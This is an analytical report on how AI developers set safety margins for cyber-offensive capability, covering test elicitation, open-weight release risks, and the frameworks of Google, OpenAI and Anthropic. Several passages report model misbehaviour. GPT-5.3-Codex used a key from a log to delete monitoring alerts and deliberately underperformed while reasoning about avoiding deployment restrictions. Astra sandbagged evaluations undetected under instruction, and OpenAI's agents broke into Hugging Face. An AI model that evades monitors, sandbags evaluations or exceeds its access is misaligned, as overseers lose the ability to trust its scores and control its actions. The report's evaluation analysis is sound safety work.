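Evaluations vary in how strongly they elicit a model's capabilities. Wei and colleagues compared their five methods with those in developers' own published tests. OpenAI had given its o3 and o4-mini models 12 attempts at each challenge, and Anthropic had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. According to Wei and colleagues, neither company had let the model revise its prompts, train on its own successes or redesign its workflow. Those tests date from early 2025, and developers may well do more now. But in March 2026 AISI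 found that organisations were still inconsistent about reporting their limits on tokens, steps and time. Readers who don't know those limits can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or to tight limits.

Even thorough testers can't try a technique that nobody has invented yet, so it matters that the developer of a hosted model can still act after release. The developer can cap the length of runs, which directly limits the largest gain in these studies, and it can suspend accounts or withdraw the model. It can also offer a better protected successor. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash with stronger safeguards against cyber misuse, and Help Net Security reports that they make the model substantially harder to trick into giving forbidden help.

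But the developer has to notice the problem first. A scaffold usually runs on the user's own computer, so the developer sees only the requests that reach its servers, and many of these look like legitimate security research. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. *E* therefore has to cover what users can gain between the discovery of a new technique and the developer's response to it, but not everything they might gain over the model's life. If the developer has tested with a large token budget and monitors use closely, an *E* of 1.5 is a plausible guess, though none of these studies measures it. If the test budget was 2.5 million tokens, 1.5 is much too low.

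### Why released weights need the widest margin

A developer gives up these controls when it publishes a model's weights. AISI points out that the loss is permanent, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private systems where nobody can monitor them. The margin then has to cover any capability users ever add. The same applies to a hosted model if someone steals its weights.

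Suppose, as an invented example, that better scaffolds, cheaper tokens and further training double an unchanged model's time horizon every 12 months. *E* is then 1.4 for a hosted model whose developer can respond within six months, and 8 for open weights that people are still using three years after release. With a capability threshold of 40 hours and an allowance of 1.5 for test errors, the hosted model would be safe to release if its measured time horizon were at most about 19 hours, and the open-weight model if its were at most 3.3 hours. This calculation omits the allowance for growth between evaluation rounds because the question is only whether to release this version.

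Recent experience suggests that an old model can improve a good deal, though probably not indefinitely. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was stronger. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai did this work itself, probably at a cost few users could match. But it started from the same base as a model whose weights were already public, so that base could support more capability than GLM-5.2's score in June showed.

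Safeguards built into open-weight models have so far done little to reduce the safety margin those models need. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish its safety work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result. But others found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the model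 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Better refusal training would not solve the problem, because users who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At the prices AISI quoted in July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though the two performed roughly equally on narrow cyber tasks. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. In controlled experiments reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to work out how to attack versions of Firefox that had not yet received them. It succeeded against six recent releases, using roughly $1,000 of computing for each.

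The risk from releasing a model's weights also depends on what else is available. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was 6-7 months behind the closed ones on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind this estimate. On Epoch's cyber index, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and October's leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

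Epoch counts its lag of six to seven months back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it trailed the closed models by only four or five months at release. That fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

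A developer of open-weight models can fairly argue that a very wide margin is unnecessary for a model that is already behind the best open-weight alternative. If a stronger open-weight model will appear within months, what users eventually add to today's model hardly matters, because attackers will have switched to the newer one. The argument is much weaker for the leading open-weight model, because its release is what gives attackers the new ability. And if every developer relied on this argument, each could excuse its own release by pointing to the next one.

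The lag limits how long closed-model developers' safeguards can keep an ability out of general use. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, six to seven months is at most about one and a half doublings. Defenders with early access to the closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners did this with Mythos Preview, finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After that time, attackers who could not get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to get similar help from an open-weight model without effective safeguards.

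## What happened when Gemini models crossed the cyber alert threshold

A Gemini model first crossed Google's cyber alert threshold in spring 2025. Google kept judging its new models to be below the cyber CCL until October 2026, when it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached that level.

### The first alert, in spring 2025

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers two versions of the model, from March and May. Google tested the March version on two groups of challenges. The older group had 102 challenges from a high-school competition, Google's own collection and the training company Hack The Box. The model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

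The newer group was the 50 challenges that Google had commissioned from an outside company and later called its "key skills" benchmark. They test reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack). Google set the easy challenges at the level of a college student, the medium ones at the level of a graduate student, and the hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional.

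| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| May 2025 | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google had two cyber CCLs at the time, one for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. It concluded that the model had reached neither CCL but had passed the alert threshold for the second, known as the uplift CCL. The older challenges were not relevant to the uplift CCL. Google reasoned that a model that failed them could not fully automate an attack but might still speed up a human attacker in phases the challenges didn't cover.

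Google DeepMind warned in the card that a revised version might reach the CCL "in the next few months" or, more vaguely elsewhere, "in the foreseeable future". About 17 months passed between the card and the October 2026 verdict on Gemini 4 Argon. This delay doesn't make the forecast wrong, because Google had only called the outcome possible. Google also rewrote the CCL in September 2025 and stopped judging models by the tenfold reduction in cost, so a model might have met the original definition in the meantime.

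Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the last model for which Google could use its safety buffer in cyber as intended. Google's tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would not reach a CCL, and its own tests of Gemini 2.5 indicated that it had not. The model card describes the alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs, whereas Google's framework places them only "marginally earlier".

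### Gemini 3 Pro and the end-to-end challenges

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version released in August 2025 that uses more computation for reasoning, also reached the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts.

This removed the main reason Google had given for placing its models below the CCL. In May, Google DeepMind had called the hard challenges "representative of real-world scenarios" and based its verdict largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure to solve most of them. In November, it described the same set as a test of individual bottlenecks, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. It now based its verdict on a second set of 13 end-to-end challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro could complete.

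The new challenges were harder and more realistic than the old ones, but Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero is better evidence that it can't automate attacks than that it can't provide uplift to human attackers. Google reasoned in May that a model unable to carry out an attack alone may still make a human attacker much faster. The published result, which Google called preliminary, counts only complete attacks, so Gemini 3 Pro might have completed most stages of several attacks and still scored zero. Google's specialists reviewed the results before they reached a verdict, so they could have taken partial progress into account.

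Outside testers found some signs of uplift in a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It was quicker than people at well-defined tool use and at basic reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It did worse on hard tasks. Google considered these findings consistent with its own. A skilled attacker could still use the time saved on routine work to attack more targets.

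Google DeepMind also ran automated checks in every domain for sandbagging, or failing on purpose, and found none. Staff read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests for signs of it too, and in those tests Gemini 3 Pro sometimes wrote that it was in an artificial environment. Google DeepMind describes no such manual search for the cyber tests, although deliberate failure would matter most when a model scores zero.

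### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind found it stronger in cyber than Gemini 3 Pro, above the alert threshold but below the CCL. The company published no challenge scores. Testers ran the model with and without Deep Think, by then one of its modes. After accounting for the cost of the extra computation, it did considerably worse with Deep Think, and even with a lot of extra computation, the results did not indicate higher ability.

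This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that larger token budgets help models a lot in cyber tasks. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations used the extra computation differently. AISI let a model work on a task for longer, so it could run commands, see what failed and try again, while Deep Think mainly adds reasoning. A model that doesn't know how a server is configured learns more by probing it than by thinking about it. If that is right, the Deep Think result rules out only one way users could get better performance from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

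In the spring and summer, Google mainly released smaller models in its Flash series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, describes a model that "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new abilities relevant to the CCLs compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google still ran additional cyber tests because earlier models in the series had passed the alert threshold. It found the model below the cyber CCL. The card gives no cyber scores either.

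Google then tested Gemini 3.7 Flash under version 3.1 of its framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a model card dated 26 August, named Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash as the company's most generally capable models and reported that neither had reached any Tracked or Critical Capability Level (CCL). There is no Tracked Capability Level for cyber, so for cyber this means only that the models were below the CCL. Readers had to follow a reference to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to learn that Gemini 3.1 Pro was past the alert threshold.

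One week later, on 2 September, Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash, its third Flash release in six weeks. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing "significant leaps" over Gemini 3.7 Flash in software engineering and agentic tasks. Google DeepMind relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash for the frontier safety section of *Gemini 3.8 Flash* and found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model.

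Both statements can be true, since better software engineering doesn't always mean better hacking. But AISI has found the two skills rising together, so a large gain in one is a reason to test the other. AISI also estimates that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, and six weeks is nearly a third of that doubling period. Three releases in that period, each judged mainly against the one before, could add up to a gain that no single comparison would show.

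Google announced a specialised version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, on the same day. Pichai called it the company's "most capable" cybersecurity model. According to Plumb, the model scored 86.2 per cent on CyberGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, and 47.2 per cent on CWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can repair them. On an internal Google test covering 20 programming languages, it found vulnerabilities more than 70 per cent of the time.

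By September, Google's best cyber model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised version of a small model. It may not have been closer to the CCL than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because finding and repairing flaws is only part of an attack. But the August verdict on Google's most generally capable models was no longer enough to determine whether it was.

### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's next flagship on 30 September, five weeks after the August card, as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. In October, Google reported that the model had solved all 12 end-to-end scenarios, compared with five for the previous generation, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the cyber CCL.

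Steady progress could explain the rise from solving none of the scenarios to solving all of them in eleven months, even though it looks sudden. At AISI's doubling time, the length of task that a model can handle grows about fivefold over that period. If the scenarios are all of roughly similar difficulty, a fivefold gain could easily be enough to solve them all.

Google's scoring rule may also exaggerate the change. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough to solve it. Under that rule, a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt would solve about four of 12 scenarios. A model with a 5 per cent chance would solve nearly all of them, even though it fails 19 times out of 20. If Google kept the rule for Gemini 4 Argon, solving all 12 would show that the model can complete each attack, but not that it does so reliably.

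The end-to-end set is now saturated, and the hard challenges were already close to saturated a year earlier. Google needs a harder test for its next model.

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL because it failed every end-to-end challenge. Gemini 4 Argon solved every scenario, but Google didn't treat this as proof that the model was above the CCL. This caution is reasonable, because the CCL is about harm at severe scale and the simulations only approximate real attacks. It makes little practical difference, since a "cannot rule out" verdict calls for the same safeguards as a verdict that the model is above the CCL.

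### Why the results are hard to compare

| Date | Model | Google's cyber results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Past the alert threshold, below the CCLs |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 end-to-end | Past the alert threshold, below the CCL |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores in the card | Past the alert threshold, below the CCL |
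| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Additional tests, no scores in the card | Below the CCL |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 12 end-to-end, against five for the previous generation | Cannot rule out the CCL |

Only Gemini 3 Pro has a published score on both sets, so it is the only link between the first two rows of scores and the last. The lack of scores in early 2026 matters because at some point between November 2025 and October 2026, Google's models went from solving none of the end-to-end challenges to solving five. That was the clearest available sign that they were approaching the CCL, and outsiders could not see it in the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

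The end-to-end set also shrank from 13 challenges in 2025 to 12 in 2026. The two scores are almost directly comparable if Google only dropped one challenge, but not if it rebuilt the set. The first set supposedly has 50 challenges, but the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro add up to only 48.

The score of the first model to set off the alert is uncertain. The 2025 card lists four of 12 hard challenges as solved, but Google DeepMind's later report on Gemini 3 Pro lists six of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The higher score might come from a later version, Deep Think or more attempts.

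Google changed the test conditions from model to model, as it openly acknowledges:

| Model | Attempts at each challenge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard challenges, 32 to 46 on the others |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 |

Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra attempts can't explain its higher score. But it was allowed more than the 40 steps per attempt that earlier models had, and it had new tools, including web search and a program for reading long files. Some of the rise from six to 11 may come from the extra steps and tools. Google DeepMind states that it would rather measure its newest models accurately than keep the tests the same, because older models are further from the CCLs. This is the right priority for a danger test, but Google could also have made the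 scores easier to compare by running an older model with the new tools. That would have shown how much of the gain came from the model itself.

The September 2025 rewording of the CCLs is harder to correct for, and the weapons domain shows that it can change whether a model reaches an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind explains that the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be so, but the change removed an alert without any sign that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think.

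Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro continued to meet a cyber alert threshold under the new framework. Google has never published the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders can only narrow down where it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges, none of them hard, and did not trigger the alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of 48, four of them hard, and did. If the alert depended only on the score, the original threshold was somewhere between those two results. For the threshold under the new framework, outsiders know only that Gemini 3 Pro met it by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have met it.

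In November 2025 Google still described the tests' purpose as estimating how far a model would reduce an attacker's costs, which had been the CCL's criterion before September. To get from lower costs to expected harm, Google's specialists have to judge how many more attacks would follow and how much damage each would do, so a reader could not reproduce their verdict from the test scores alone.

### What the response plan produced

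When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert, Google DeepMind said it would respond by testing models more often and accelerating its safeguards. The model cards show that it did both.

The alert led to extra testing within weeks. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated some of the cyber tests but relied on the March results for every other domain. The new version was better at coding by some measures, rising from 70.4 to 75.6 per cent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, but performed about as well as before in cyber. Google also ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash a year later because of the alert. Without it, Google could have approved both models based on earlier results.

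Google's framework doesn't specify how often to test, but Google published cyber assessments about every three months, in May, August and November 2025 and in February, May and August 2026. These are publication dates, and some of the tests were much lighter than others. Still, they suggest that in practice the alert threshold had to leave room for roughly three months of progress between tests, or about two-thirds of a doubling at AISI's rate.

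Google also released Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards that its rules did not yet require. It filtered requests and trained the model to refuse dangerous ones, and judged that these measures substantially reduced the risk. Google DeepMind does not allow the model to give concrete help with an attack. The model may analyse a publicly known exploit, discuss secure programming, or answer general questions about offensive techniques if the answer is easy to find online and the request has no specific target.

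A rule like this depends on how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Google had teams inside and outside the company attack the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, but published no figures on how often they succeeded. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, model cards from the summer of 2026, report that the company had recently strengthened its frontier safety measures and was still working on resistance to jailbreaks. Both list this work under known limitations.

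The "cannot rule out" verdict meant that Gemini 4 Argon needed a safety case. In its October report on the model, Google DeepMind therefore separately evaluated whether its cyber safeguards cover all the requests they should and whether people can get around them. The report also covers monitoring after release and action against accounts that misuse the model.

Google staged the release as well. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), the first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they received the model without its cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. Google published its account of how it approached the model's safety, *Developing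 Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, almost two weeks after the defenders' rollout was announced.

Defenders often need the help that guardrails block, which is a reason to remove them even from the first Gemini model that might have reached the cyber CCL. To confirm that a flaw is serious, a security team may have to write a working exploit for one specific system, which Google's rules for Gemini 3 Pro prohibited. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. If defenders can find and fix such flaws before the general release, fewer will be left for other people to exploit with the model.

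For these first users, protection against misuse depends on whom Google admits and any monitoring it does of their work. A stolen account or a dishonest employee at a trusted organisation would give an attacker the model's full cyber ability without refusals. Each organisation that Google admits adds to this risk, but also helps defenders fix more flaws before the model's wider release.

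## The margins used by OpenAI and Anthropic and required by the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI uses precautionary classification rather than an alert threshold like Google's. It treats a model as having reached a capability threshold once it cannot rule out that the model has done so. Anthropic set a numerical buffer in 2023 but later dropped the number. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers must have a safety margin but can choose its size.

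### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels of cyber risk. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two, High and Critical, because the lower two had played no part in the company's decisions.

| Level | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | The model makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Removed |
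| High | With tools, the model develops high-value exploits against well-protected targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Critical | The model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks on well-protected targets from a high-level goal | Almost the same, but the exploits need only cover "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

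Medium was the closest thing OpenAI had to an alert threshold for cyber. In 2023 the company argued that tracking grades of risk would help it get ahead of growing threats. Without Medium, a model's classification doesn't show whether it is approaching High. The new wording also made Critical easier to reach, because it requires a model to break many important systems, which testers can check, instead of all software, which nobody could demonstrate.

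Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm (defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development, even before any release, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

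*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, found the new structure more sensible but expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber. Cyber is the only category whose High level also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, so setting its threshold too high would delay those safeguards too.

### How OpenAI allows for gains after a test

In 2023 OpenAI planned to forecast how risks would develop, to gain lead time for safeguards. It also planned to test models fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to approximate the worst case it knew of, and to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google's first testing interval was a sixfold increase in effective compute, or about 2.6 doublings, so OpenAI's rule called for tests more than twice as often.

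OpenAI's 2025 framework ties new assessments to planned releases, not to a compute interval. Every frontier model needs one, and so does an existing model if a change such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights undermines its earlier assessment. Incremental updates need one only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains. OpenAI therefore has to notice the gain before the rule applies, much as Google does with later versions of its models.

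OpenAI relies on strong elicitation to account for gains that users find after release. Its testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should also try fine-tuning if OpenAI intends to publish the weights. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model, and promises to take this uncertainty into account. It gives no figure for how far above the bound the real ability might lie, so its framework has no published equivalent of *E* in the margin formula.

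OpenAI makes two further allowances for error. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so a model can't appear weak by declining to answer. If a model may be failing on purpose, the framework calls for a test method that overcomes this or for a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

The framework also contains an informal alert: if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before formally determining whether it has. This serves the same purpose as Google's response plan, but OpenAI has published no score or other condition that would trigger the alert.

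### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High

In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cyber capability, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated both judgments for GPT-5.2-Codex. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that every one had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on it.

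- Professional capture-the-flag challenges test the discovery and use of flaws. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each and reports the chance of at least one success in 12.
- CVE-Bench tests consistency. The model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, and the score is its average success rate over three attempts, so one lucky success counts for little.
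- Cyber ranges test complete attacks on simulated networks. One success in 16 attempts is enough to pass a scenario.

OpenAI can rule out High if a model fails any of the three tests. Passing all three doesn't establish that a model is High, because the tests lack active defenders and the clutter of a real network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

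Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

The rule is cautious about a model that passes all three tests, but much less cautious about one that fails any of them. Suppose a High model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test. If the chances are independent, it passes all three only 73 per cent of the time, and OpenAI would wrongly clear it the other 27 per cent of the time. To prevent this, OpenAI has to set each canary well below the score it would expect from a High model. That gap is in effect a safety margin, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

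The scores of the preceding models show how little warning the tests gave. The table sets OpenAI's cyber ranges beside tests by Irregular, the outside security company:

| Model | OpenAI's cyber ranges | Irregular: network attacks | Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular: evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 of 15 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 of 15 | 100% | 80% | 53% |
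| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 86% | 72% | 53% |

On the ranges, both GPT-5.2 models did slightly worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and then GPT-5.3-Codex did much better. (The score for GPT-5.2 Thinking counts four scenarios with no listed result as failures.) Anyone extrapolating from the first three scores would have expected no rise. The rise is also uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

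The transcripts are better evidence of improvement. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out its flaw and exploit the flaw to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them.

On the other two tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex, with equal results on capture-the-flag challenges and 90 per cent against 87 per cent on CVE-Bench. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked operational consistency, which CVE-Bench is supposed to measure. If OpenAI based the High classification on CVE-Bench, the canary threshold was between 87 and 90 per cent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that gap is about three attempts out of 102.

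Irregular's results wouldn't have singled out GPT-5.3-Codex either, since GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat it in every category, although Irregular ran the older models in a different scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" and finds the model strong on narrow tasks but weak at long-term planning and evasion. OpenAI may therefore have classified the model as High too early, which is the kind of error a developer accepts when it classifies models as a precaution.

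GPT-5.3-Codex also found ways around the tests. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. OpenAI closed the loophole, ran the scenario again and recorded a failure. Google, by contrast, had counted Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts as successes after expert review. OpenAI's procedure is cleaner, but it is not obviously more cautious as a test of danger, because a real attacker could also use a key left in a log.

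Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about capabilities such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to. In some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report this for hacking tests, but the finding still strengthens the case for classifying a model as High before test scores prove it has the capability, because a model that deliberately underperforms might never produce those scores.

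OpenAI took months to prepare the safeguards for High. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked risk by account and sent some high-risk traffic to a weaker model. Logged-in users kept access to the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI applied the same rule one level higher six months later. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been classified as High.

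Because of this doubt, OpenAI immediately required isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

This time the proof followed within weeks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks models to build exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, testers built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

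OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists it as the company's first model at Critical, the highest level in the framework.

High in effect gave OpenAI six months' warning of Critical, but the company hadn't finished preparing by August. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 the update was still a plan, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and many research workloads were on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra using the 2025 definitions.

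It is hard to tell whether OpenAI met its own requirement to halt development. Before reaching any verdict on Astra, it paused some frontier training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. It then continued smaller runs under stricter controls and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI evidently decided it had, but it hadn't published a Critical standard beforehand that outsiders could use to check that decision.

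OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also warned users that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The next verdict may be harder to reach. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. This is evidence of what the model can do under instruction rather than of its usual behavior, and OpenAI found that it generally respected security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But to rule out a capability, a developer needs to know that a low score reflects the model's real ability, and monitoring the model's written reasoning now gives less assurance of that.

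### Anthropic's numerical buffer and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that triggered the tests would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of real concern.

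The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so training could continue while staff ran the tests. Suppose the dangerous ability appears at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 10. A model just under 10 units at one test is just under 40 at the next, and it can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches 60. Google's first framework used a factor of six for both the interval and the buffer, which left no room to continue training during the tests.

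This is still the clearest margin any of the three companies has stated. But like Google's margin, it depended on an uncertain link between compute and ability, which reinforcement learning has since weakened.

Anthropic's second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold compute trigger but allowed six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, instead of three, to build up before a full assessment. It replaced the sixfold buffer with staff's judgment of whether a model was far enough below a threshold, aided by an informal forecast of how much the model's results would improve before the next round of testing. A forecast can account for progress that doesn't come from more compute, but outsiders can't check an informal one as easily as a stated factor of six.

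Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used precautionary classification. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The second version of Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" only as a capability that the company would investigate, although the Frontier Model Forum includes it in its table of members' cyber thresholds. A cyber result therefore could not by itself move a model to a higher safety level, and there was no threshold below which to set a margin.

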